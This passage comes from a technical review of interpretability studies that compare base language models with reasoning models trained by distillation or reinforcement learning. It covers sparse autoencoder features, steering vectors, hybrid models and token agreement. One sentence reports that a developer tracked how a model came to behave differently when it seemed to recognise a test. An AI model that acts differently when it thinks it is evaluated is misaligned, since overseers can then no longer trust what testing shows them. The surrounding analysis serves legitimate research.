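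|---|---|---|---|
| Base | General | 6% | 0% |
| Distilled | General | 9% | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning | 17% | 4% |
| Distilled (text switched first) | Reasoning | 78% | 60% |
| Distilled (model switched first) | Reasoning | 73% | 51% |

A feature's absence from an SAE's dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Galichin and colleagues conclude that most of their 46 features emerge only after reasoning fine-tuning. But they found all 46 in the distilled model, and an SAE trained on that same model with general text contained none of them. Web pages and similar text rarely activate a feature for hesitating over a calculation, so the SAE was unlikely to learn one.

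The more useful comparison is between the two models reading the same reasoning text. The SAE contained 4% of the features for the base model and 51% to 60% for the distilled one. The method could account for some of this gap, because the SAEs in the last two rows had two rounds of extra training and the base model's had only one. The test also missed 40% to 49% of the features even in the distilled model.

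Rotation is another possible cause, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two SAEs trained on the same model find slightly different versions of a feature, with a cosine of 0.8. Suppose distillation also turns the feature's direction by 35 degrees, as it turned the safety direction in this Llama model. If the two changes are unrelated, the final cosine is about

0.8 × cos 35° = 0.66

and the feature counts as absent, although the base model has it in a slightly different direction. A researcher could avoid this problem by applying the distilled model's SAE to the base model's activations on reasoning text and checking whether the 46 features are active in the same places.

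Baek and Tegmark found that some of the features most specific to the base model were also active in reasoning. They think these features detect only the word "wait", because steering along them didn't make the base model correct itself more, and because the base model rarely writes "wait". This is reasonable evidence that the base model doesn't use these features to correct itself. The base model could still represent that a correction is due when it reads someone else's work. Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction in a base model, which suggests that it does. In that case, distillation would have reweighted an existing structure.

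### New computation or new vocabulary

Since all these researchers used words such as "wait" to find or test their features, the features might detect only the words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this on several models, including the distilled Llama model with Galichin and colleagues' SAE.

For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from general web text. They didn't specifically test the 46 hand-picked features. They found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. In the distilled Llama model, with competition mathematics as the reasoning text, 46 of the 100 features responded strongly to the inserted tokens, 31 responded more weakly and 23 showed no clear response. With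 more general questions, the numbers were 25, 34 and 41. Across all 22 combinations, 45% to 90% of the features responded at least weakly.

They then used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for exceptions among the features that hadn't responded. It wrote ordinary text meant to activate a feature, and paraphrased reasoning to keep the feature inactive. Many features responded to set phrases such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed. None of the 248 features they examined this way met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

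None of the 248 features passed, but the test was very strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and a search that long might find them for almost any feature. Running the same search on features with an undisputed meaning, such as one for French text, would show how many of them can pass.

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might capture words more readily than reasoning. Suppose the activation during reflection has two parts, each of length 1. One is a fixed direction for the word "wait". The other depends on what the model is reflecting on and is spread over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. If the sparsity penalty shrinks every component by 0.3 and sets any smaller than 0.3 to zero, the "wait" component keeps a strength of 0.7, while the other part disappears entirely about three-quarters of the time. The SAE would then show a feature for "wait",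 and the part that depends on the content of the reflection would end up in the reconstruction error.

Longer reasoning under steering fits this explanation too. If a feature only makes "wait" more likely, amplifying it will still lengthen the solution, because the model usually follows the word with another round of checking. But a feature that detects "wait" could still contribute to the reasoning if later steps depend on the model having written the word. Ma and colleagues accept that words and reasoning often occur together, and that reasoning may be spread over many features that their test can't assess one at a time.

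Hu and colleagues give the best evidence on how much hesitation contributes to accuracy. At every layer they kept the base model's MLP and trained a small sparse network T, which they call a transcoder adapter, to supply the difference:

MLP(base) + T ≈ MLP(distilled)

The rest of the network came from the distilled model. Without the adapters, this hybrid showed little sign of long reasoning. With them, it wrote solutions about as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy. The base model's top prediction for the next token differed from the distilled model's 39.2% of the time. With an average of only about three active adapter features per token across the whole network, that rate fell to 13.6%.

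A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% seemed specific to reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may have added more knowledge of these subjects than mechanisms for reasoning. But these are counts, and a few features could matter more than thousands of others. A feature that activates on mathematical text could also carry out a reasoning step.

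The removal experiment is more informative. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing them from the adapters cut solution length by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the distilled model also shortened its solutions and lowered accuracy only slightly. Much of the distilled model's hesitation therefore seems to be a stylistic habit that contributes little to accuracy, at least on these benchmarks.

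An adapter feature is a new computation by design, because it exists only to describe how the distilled model's MLPs differ from the base model's. But the information it responds to may not be new, as Hu and colleagues point out. Distillation could have connected a signal the base model already had, such as uncertainty about the last step, to the output "wait".

### How well the base model's dictionary still fits

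If training created many new features, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model should describe the later model poorly. Kissane and colleagues tested this on chat models in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (2024). They replaced the activations at one layer of the chat version of Mistral-7B with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. According to Tsatsos, the base model's SAE preserved 98.85% of the performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. But the base model's SAE worked poorly on the first version of Gemma 2B.

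In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse on the chat models. Switching from web pages to chat conversations caused most of the loss, about 5%, and switching the model added 2% to 3%. Layer depth may matter too. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a model that generates text by diffusion, and found that the base SAE worked about as well as one trained on the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest.

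*Feature Drift* then examined the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For each of these tokens, it computed the Jaccard index of the two models' sets of active features, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since each model had 100 features active at a time, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. *Feature Drift* concludes that chat training mostly makes existing features active in new places, which it calls feature drift.

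Part of this drift may come from the SAE. It keeps only the 100 strongest features, so a small disturbance could push many weak ones in or out. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 1B, where the cosine similarity of the activations stayed above 0.96 throughout fine-tuning while the similarity of the SAE's features fell steeply. Adding random disturbances of the same size to the base model's activations would show how much the features change by chance.

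The evidence on refusal is stronger because it includes an intervention. *Feature Drift* applied the base model's SAE to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in each model. Only five features were on both lists. The paper then combined the features on the chat model's list to approximate that model's refusal direction. Removing this approximation reduced the chat model's safe answers from nearly all to about 10%, which was as effective as removing the refusal direction itself. An approximation made from the base model's list reduced them only to about 70%. So features already in the base model's SAE can control refusal after chat training, although the better approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction.

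The same may not hold for reasoning, which *Feature Drift* lists as a behaviour still to be tested. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) comes closer to testing it. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of mathematical reasoning examples, and found that the training mainly affected a small group of SAE features at layer 25. This looks like reweighting of existing features, but a fixed dictionary would miss any feature that the training created.

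### Comparisons that involve reinforcement learning

Jiralerspong and Bricken's second comparison, which used 100 million pairs of tokens, was between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Only GPT-OSS-20B had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The two models come from different base models, so a feature found in only one of them, such as the one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, could have come from pretraining.

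Developers can make better comparisons because they have every checkpoint of their own models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the results in its system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Anthropic compared the model's internals during training to track how it came to behave differently when it seemed to recognise a test. This is a narrower aim than listing everything that reinforcement learning changed.

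The evidence for new reasoning features therefore comes from distillation. A distilled model learns by imitating text full of "wait" and "alternatively", so we would expect it to develop features for those words even if it learned nothing else about reasoning. A crosscoder trained on a zero-RL pair would avoid this problem, because zero-RL training gives the model no reasoning examples to copy. But the training would need to have changed the model substantially, and the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Tsatsos examined were so close to their base models that a crosscoder might find almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write "wait" far more often, so it would be a better subject, though more expensive to study. If DeepSeek-V3-Base had the same hesitation features, active in the same places, reinforcement learning would have put existing features to new use. If the features were missing even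 when the base model read R1-Zero's own reasoning, and the result held up against the known artefacts, it would be the first good evidence here of a feature that reinforcement learning created.

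## Producing reasoning behaviour by steering the base model

Feature comparisons can show that a base model contains a signal, but not how that signal would affect the model's output. Steering the base model tests the effect more directly.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* found directions in reasoning models that control how often they backtrack or express uncertainty. Two later studies steered base models, with results that seem to conflict. Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction in a base model, but steering the model along it never produced backtracking. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained vectors that did produce reasoning behaviour in base models and sometimes closed most of the accuracy gap with reasoning models.

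### A direction that triggers backtracking in only one model

Ward and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences. The researchers then ran both models on the distilled model's solutions.

In each model, they computed a difference-in-means vector for backtracking. The most effective vectors came from layer 10 of 32 and from tokens about 13 to 8 positions before the backtracking sentence, usually near the start of the previous sentence. A vector taken from the backtracking sentence itself worked less well. Using earlier tokens also makes the vector less likely to represent only the word "Wait".

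This gave them two vectors, one from each model, and they tried both vectors on both models.

| Vector computed from | Added to Llama-3.1-8B | Added to the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Distilled model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, or an angle of 42 degrees. They had similar effects on the distilled model, so they probably capture much the same thing. The angle is slightly larger than the 35 degrees that Tsatsos found between the safety directions of the same two models.

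The base model's vector also had a far larger effect than any of five alternatives: the average activation, random noise, a multiple of the model's own activation, a vector from sentences that made a deduction, and a vector from sentences that set up the problem. Random noise made the distilled model write "Wait" slightly more often, and the text stayed coherent, so disturbing this model in almost any way may make it a little more likely to backtrack.

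Ward and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, to check whether the vector simply raised the probability of certain words. The base model's layer-10 vector did not raise the scores for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking. So the layer-10 vector seems to represent something that leads to backtracking rather than the words that mark it.

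The base model already had this direction, so training reweighted it. Training may also have created the connection from the direction to backtracking, though Ward and colleagues didn't look for it in the network.

### What the backtracking result leaves open

Nobody knows what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues tested whether it stands for something like uncertainty and got inconclusive results. It is active on many tokens in varied contexts, and it doesn't predict well where the model will backtrack. Steering also works only at moderate strengths, not small ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. If so, steering pushes one signal much further than it normally goes.

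Their measure of backtracking is also rough, because it counts how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by keyword as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the strongest settings. The researchers read flagged sentences themselves and judged about 83% to be backtracking. Even so, some of the measured increase is probably the word "Wait" with no change of approach after it.

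The keywords could have missed real backtracking in the base model. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to reason in R1's style, so it is unlikely to write "hmm" in a solution. If steering made it write "that can't be right" instead, the count would stay at zero. Human readers could settle this by checking the steered text. A researcher could also steer the base model while it continues one of the distilled model's solutions, where "Wait" has already appeared several times and would be natural to write.

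The distilled model never went through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows only that supervised fine-tuning can repurpose an existing direction. Ward and colleagues studied only this pair of models and describe the result as an existence proof.

### Sorting reasoning into kinds of step

Venhoff and colleagues wanted to explain the whole difference in performance, not just a single behaviour. Their method, constructive model diffing, adds interpretable parts to the base model and measures how close the result comes to the reasoning model. Some of these parts, called mechanisms, are steering vectors that each make the base model produce one type of reasoning step. The others, called heuristics, determine when each vector is applied.

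Venhoff and colleagues released the work in October 2025, and a heavily revised version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The basic method is the same in both versions, but the results for distilled models are very different.

The first task was to find out what types of step reasoning models take. Each reasoning model answered 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, which produced about 430,000 sentences. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence to get one vector x, and trained a very small SAE on these vectors:

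z = the 3 largest entries of W(enc) × (x − b), with the rest set to zero

x̂ = W(dec) × z + b

Most SAEs have tens of thousands of features, but these had between 5 and 50. With so few, the SAE has to sort sentences into broad groups. A language model then read examples from each group and wrote a title and description. In the smallest model studied, the groups included "Stating Known Equations", "Answer Declarations" and "Legal Findings and Conclusions", the last because MMLU-Pro covers law. Other language models scored each set of groups on how reliably they could recognise each group's members, how well the sentences fitted their groups, and how distinct the groups were. Ten to twenty groups were usually enough.

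The evidence that these groups are types of reasoning is mixed. A person labelled 15 of them without seeing the model's titles, and the two sets of labels matched fully for eight groups and partly for six. Where they differed, the person's label was usually a subject, such as calculating physical properties, while the model's was usually a mental operation, such as applying known formulas. Some groups may therefore depend partly on topic.

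Venhoff and colleagues also retrained one SAE with five random seeds and found that 93% of its features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This figure may overstate how stable the features are, because they report elsewhere that different features within a single SAE often had cosine similarities close to 1. If that was true of this SAE, two unrelated features could count as counterparts. They argue that the main result requires only a reasonable set of categories, and that other ways of sorting sentences would probably work as well.

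### Training a vector for each kind of step

For each category, the researchers collected the sentences that activated its feature most strongly, along with the text before them. They then froze the base model's weights and trained a vector v to make the base model more likely to write those sentences:

loss(v) = −(sum over the sentence's tokens of log P(token | earlier text, with v added))

Here P is the base model's probability for the token. In the October version, they added v a little over a third of the way through the network.

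These vectors come from optimisation, which searches for any direction that makes the base model write the desired text, including directions the model would never use on its own. Ward and colleagues instead used a difference in means, which records how the base model's activations vary as it reads.

The two studies may seem to disagree because the base model has a signal that a correction is due and can write a correction, but lacks the connection between them. Steering along the signal would then do nothing, while a trained vector could produce the correction directly. This is only a possibility, because nobody has tested both kinds of vector on the same behaviour in one base model.

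Training a vector is also close to fine-tuning, even though it is described as involving "no weight updates", because adding a fixed vector at one layer has the same effect as changing a bias term there. The change is very small. Rank-1 adapters, which make similarly small changes to weights, can also recover much of a reasoning model's accuracy. But 15 vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B contain only 23,040 numbers. It would be hard to fit a method for solving equations into so few, so when the vectors work, the base model probably supplies most of the problem-solving ability.

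### The hybrid model

The vectors don't decide when to act, so Venhoff and colleagues use the reasoning model for that. In their hybrid model, the base model writes all the text, one token at a time:

1. The reasoning model reads the text so far, and the small SAE finds the most active category in its activations.
2. A "disagreement gate" allows steering only where the two models' predictions differ.
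3. If steering is allowed, the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, at a strength that a small network predicts.
4. The base model writes the next token.

One of their example problems is to find the maximum of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B settles on a wrong answer. The hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a zero-RL model, makes an estimate, rejects it as too low, and tries particular values until it reaches the right answer, 17.

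The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

### Recovery after RL and after distillation

The 2026 version covers nine pairs. The table shows how often the hybrid steered on three sets of mathematics problems, along with average recovery.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Tokens steered | Average recovery |
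|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B) | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 5–12% | About 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | SFT | 12–24% | About 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 22–29% | About 20% |

The abstract of the final version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* gives 11% for SFT instead of 8.5%. The four distilled pairs average about 8.5%, and adding QwQ-32B raises the average to about 10.7%, so the 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, which the same abstract counts separately as mixed. (The 20% figure for QwQ-32B is calculated from these two averages.) An earlier abstract listed five RL-trained pairs, apparently with QwQ-32B as the fifth. If QwQ-32B had stayed in that group, the RL average would have been about 65%.

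The gap between RL and distillation is large no matter how QwQ-32B is classified. The hybrid steered the distilled pairs more often than the RL pairs, so too little steering in the distilled pairs doesn't explain the gap.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms its base model already has, while distillation adds new ones. Their second piece of evidence is that the category vectors reached a much lower loss when the categories came from RL models, which suggests that the base model could reproduce those models' reasoning steps more easily.

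### How the results changed between versions

The October version supported a different conclusion about distillation. It tested five pairs, with these results on MATH500.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% |
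| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The hybrid closed more than half the gap for the two larger distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues took this to suggest that distillation, like RLVR, may mainly teach a model when to use its skills. Their best result came from QwQ-32B, which they treated as a model trained directly with RLVR.

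In this version, recovery was much better in the larger models. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that small models have less clean steering directions. But the two weakest results came from a model specialised in mathematics and from the only Llama model, so size may not fully explain the difference.

The October hybrid instead tried several steering strengths and several spans of earlier tokens at each steered token, and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The full search covered 50 combinations of strength and span for the three smaller base models. With only six combinations, recovery for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 60% to 39% on MATH500 and from 65% to zero on GSM8K.

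Low recovery can therefore mean that the researchers haven't found the right way to steer, even if the base model has the mechanism. A successful hybrid shows that the base model can produce the steps if something else guides it, but a failed one is much weaker evidence, especially for pairs on which an earlier version of the same method did far better. The half of the 2026 conclusion that says distillation installs new mechanisms is therefore less well supported than the other half, because it rests mostly on failures.

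The only independent attempt to reproduce the October results had little success. *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'* (Nasvytis, 2025) tested the smallest pair on 500 GSM8K problems. The original paper reported 83.8% accuracy for the base model and 80.8% for the hybrid, while Nasvytis got 78.4% and 59.4%. Steering therefore lowered accuracy by 19 points in the reproduction, compared with 3 points in the original.

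Part of the difference may come from how answers were marked. Using a language model as a judge was too expensive, so Nasvytis extracted final answers with a program, which sometimes rejected correct answers in an unusual format. Venhoff and colleagues later checked their own automatic judge against a person and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The reproduction also doesn't test the larger gains, because the reasoning model in this pair did no better than its base model, leaving no gap to close.

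### Separating style from timing

A hybrid could also improve for reasons other than choosing the right step at the right time. In October, Venhoff and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. That version of the hybrid included a general "bias vector", which they trained on random stretches of the reasoning model's text rather than on any one category. They removed or scrambled the other parts and measured accuracy on MATH500.

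| What the hybrid used | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model alone) | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector, and random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector, and trained vectors from randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Everything | 84.4% | 91% |

The trained vectors and the choice of category both matter, since scrambling either one lowers the score by about seven points, more than chance would normally produce on 500 problems. But a single vector that has nothing to do with timing closes 58% of the gap, and choosing the right category adds less than a third. On these figures, most of QwQ-32B's gain over its base model, at least on this test, did not come from learning when to use each skill.

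Venhoff and colleagues compared the base model's solutions with and without the bias vector. The base model alone wrote short numbered steps, but with the vector it restated the problem, explained its reasons, recalled relevant theorems and checked intermediate results. The researchers describe this as a change of style, though checking results could easily improve accuracy itself.

If a base model solves many more problems when it writes in a different style, its original score probably understated its ability. The base model and the hybrid received the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the difference between them. But a better prompt, perhaps with a few worked solutions in the reasoning model's style, might have closed much of the gap without steering. The base model with that prompt would be a fairer baseline for measuring what the category vectors add.

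### Whether recovery shows that RL teaches "when"

The 76% recovery for RL pairs is the best evidence in this area from models trained only by reinforcement learning. Its implications depend on how much the reasoning model helps, which abilities the vectors elicit, and whether the comparison with distillation is fair.

The reasoning model determines every point of intervention and every category, because the hybrid is designed to take the "when" of reasoning from the reasoning model and the "how" from the base model. But if the reasoning model has worked out the solution, its selections could also pass part of it to the base model.

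Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors are too few to carry the right words for hundreds of different problems. But the number of vectors matters less than how often the reasoning model chooses between them. Each choice among 15 options can carry up to 3.9 bits of information, and the October hybrid steered about 98 tokens per MATH500 problem with QwQ-32B, which gives a total of up to 380 bits. A whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10 bits. The vectors are too coarse to use anything like that capacity, and nothing suggests that they encode answers. Still, the small number of vectors doesn't rule out some leakage, particularly in the October hybrid, where the reasoning model also chose among several candidate tokens.

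One test for leakage would be to train a classifier to choose the category from the base model's own activations. If the hybrid did equally well with this classifier, the reasoning model couldn't be supplying any of the solution. A second test would be to use the categories the reasoning model chose for a different problem of the same type, which would keep the general pattern of the reasoning but remove anything specific to the answer.

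The hybrid's most common kinds of step are also rather ordinary. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B on MATH500, the most common category was "Performing Calculations", followed by "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Case-by-Case Evaluation". For the 7B model, two of the three most common categories were calculation. Any base model that gets most MATH500 problems right can already calculate, so it isn't surprising that these mechanisms existed before reinforcement learning. Checking, backtracking and comparing approaches are more interesting candidates for new mechanisms, but an average over all the categories can't show whether the base model could already do those too.

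Recovery also drops on more difficult problems, falling to about 50–60% on harder mathematics for the 7B and 32B RL pairs. The missing 40–50% could be skill that reinforcement learning created, or it could result from imprecise steering, since small errors have more chances to accumulate over a longer solution. The results are consistent with both explanations.

This is harder to judge because Venhoff and colleagues cap answers at 2,048 tokens, and reasoning models often write much more than that on difficult problems. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so the cap understates the reasoning model's ability and makes the gap look smaller. This may be why the October version reports 79.8% on MATH500 for the distilled Llama model, while Galichin and colleagues measured 93.2%. The recovery figures therefore apply to fairly short reasoning. If reinforcement learning mainly helps models sustain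 long chains of thought, this test would miss much of its effect.

### Whether the two kinds of training had an equal chance

The RL and distilled models differ in much more than their training method. The distilled models had larger gaps to close, so the same improvement closes a smaller share of them. For example, a ten-point gain closes two-thirds of a 15-point gap but only a fifth of a 50-point gap.

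Distilled models also tend to be further from their base models than some lightly trained zero-RL models are, Tsatsos found. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models may have changed more than those zero-RL models did. But if they are still closer to their base models than the distilled models are, that alone would let a few steering vectors cover more of the distance.

The same problem affects the finding about the vectors' loss, which Venhoff and colleagues present as independent support. The loss measures how well the steered base model predicts the reasoning model's sentences. Huan and colleagues compared token ranks and found that a zero-RL model usually writes text that is already likely under its base model, so the loss would be low even without a vector. Distilled models imitate R1, whose style is much less likely under the base model, so their loss starts higher. It would be fairer to measure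 how much each vector reduces the loss compared with no steering. Both findings could arise because the RL models changed less than the distilled models.

A useful experiment would vary the teacher and the training method separately. For example, a researcher could fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on solutions written by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which was trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning. The new model would learn by imitation, but from a teacher whose writing is close to what the base model would produce. If the hybrid recovers about as much of the new model's gap as it does of the RL model's, the low recovery for R1's distilled models has more to do with R1's text than with SFT. If recovery is still around 10%, the case that imitation builds new mechanisms becomes much stronger.

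The results so far give fairly good support to the claim that when a base model goes through zero-RL on mathematics, much of its improvement on short solutions comes from using steps it could already take. The evidence that distillation works differently is weaker, but the idea is plausible because R1 is far larger than the models trained on its outputs and had abilities they lacked.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

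A parallel dispute is about which problems the models can solve, regardless of how they solve them. It usually relies on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that RLVR models write solutions their base models could already have produced, and that the range of problems they can solve often narrows as training continues. The Decoder reports that RLVR models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them with many, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that RLVR improves small steps the model can already take until it can combine them into solutions the base model didn't produce. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about six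 times in a million attempts, but at 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability depends largely on how many attempts the base model gets. The same difficulty affects the newly solved problems in Runwal and colleagues' study. Long training runs such as Nemotron ProRL's are the hardest cases for the first view, because later training can build on abilities that earlier training made reliable. The dispute was still open in 2026. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes both positions as part of a continuing debate, and the full title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. Pass@k results can't show which internal structures changed, because a model could solve new problems by combining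 old mechanisms, or develop new mechanisms without solving any more problems.

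## Comparing the models along a whole chain of thought

Each token a model generates becomes part of its input for the next one. A researcher comparing a reasoning model with its base model over a whole solution therefore has to decide whether to give both models the same text or let each continue from the text it generated itself.

### Same text or own text

If both models read the same text, the comparison measures differences in how they process it. Most of the CKA scores close to 1 come from comparisons of this kind. If each model writes its own solution, their internals can also differ because the texts differ. This second comparison is more relevant to behaviour, but it doesn't separate the effects of processing from those of the text.

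Let m(reader, text) be any measurement of a model's activations on a text, with B for the base model and R for the reasoning model. Then

m(R, R's text) − m(B, B's text) = [m(R, R's text) − m(B, R's text)] + [m(B, R's text) − m(B, B's text)]

The first bracket is the change in processing, and the second is the change in text. A study in which each model reads only its own output measures only their sum.

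The text can change a lot even if the networks are nearly identical. Suppose two models that read the same text choose the same next token 95% of the time. If agreements were independent, the chance of 100 matching tokens in a row would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%, and the first difference would come after about 20 tokens on average. Real agreements aren't independent, because models tend to disagree where several continuations are reasonable. But a long solution has many such places. After the first different token, the models are reading different texts, and their solutions can drift further apart. Two random samples from a single model also drift apart, so the difference between two samples from the base model is a useful baseline.

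### How often the base model would choose the same token

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, measured token agreement in zero-RL models from SimpleRL-Zoo. They took 50 of an RL model's solutions to MATH500 problems, written by always choosing the most likely token. They then fed each solution to the base model and checked, at every position, whether its top choice matched the token that the RL model had written. The path coverage rate is the share that matched:

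PCR = (tokens that match the base model's top choice) / (tokens checked)

The average was 96.0% for the 7B pair, 95.6% for the 14B pair and 95.2% for the 32B pair. The 32B RL model's solutions to these problems averaged about 660 tokens, so its base model would choose a different token about 32 times per solution.

Some of this agreement is to be expected, since any competent model can continue a half-copied equation. Running an unrelated base model on the same solutions would show how much of it is. Still, Hu and colleagues found that the top predictions of a base model and its distilled version differed 39% of the time, compared with 4% to 5% here. That gap is large, though the texts and models were different and SimpleRL-Zoo training is often light.

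According to Ouyang and colleagues, the differences come mainly at tokens that start a check, try another approach or go back to an earlier step. Their evidence is thin. They show worked examples and count hand-picked words such as "check" in each model's own solutions, but neither shows what share of the disagreements involve such words. The 50 solutions from the 32B model should contain roughly 1,600 disagreements, few enough for a person to sort.

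Their main experiment tests whether the change in token scores carries over to a larger model. At each token, they add the change that reinforcement learning made in a small model to the scores of a large base model:

new scores = large base + (small RL − small base)

Applying the 14B pair's change in token scores to Qwen2.5-32B raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 68.6% to 80.7%, almost matching the 81.3% of the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 3.3% to 18.3%, while the reinforcement-learned model scored 27.6%. The base model always chose its most likely token while the others sampled, so its scores aren't exactly comparable with theirs. The effect of reinforcement learning on token scores therefore doesn't depend on the internals of one particular network.

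The modified 32B model matched 96.4% of the RL model's tokens, up from 95.2%. The number of disagreements fell by only about a quarter, even though the method closed 63% to 85% of the average accuracy gap, depending on whether the change came from the 7B or the 14B pair. Many of the disagreements are probably different wordings of the same step, and a minority account for most of the gain. But token agreement measures only outputs, and two networks could produce the same token through different internal computations.

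### Latent states in each model's own solutions

The strongest case that training reorganises a model's computation as a whole comes from Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. They compared four base models with their reasoning versions on three sets of mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro. Each model wrote its own solutions, which the researchers analysed in three steps:

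1. They split each solution into sentences and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each one.
2. They trained an encoder, called CEBRA, to compress each activation into a short vector z. The encoder learns to place neighbouring sentences close together, and distant sentences or sentences from different problems far apart.
3. They fitted a switching dynamical system, which assumes that z changes from one sentence to the next according to one of a few rules.

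For a sentence in state s, the rule is

z(next) = Aₛ × z + bₛ + noise

The latent state s is a label for the rule in force. Each state has its own matrix Aₛ and vector bₛ, and a table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which state each sentence is in and refitting the rules to those estimates. The researchers chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

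A latent state is therefore a pattern in how activations move, not a part of the network. Some states correspond to recognisable stages of a solution. In the distilled 1.5B model, one state contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work.

The table shows how the states differed between each base model and its reasoning version. The effective number of states is lower when the model spends most of its time in a few of them. Persistence is the share of sentences followed by another in the same state. Transition structure measures how unequal the probabilities of moving between states are.

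| Base model → reasoning model | Effective states | Persistence | Transition structure | Persistence − 1/states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B → R1-Distill | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

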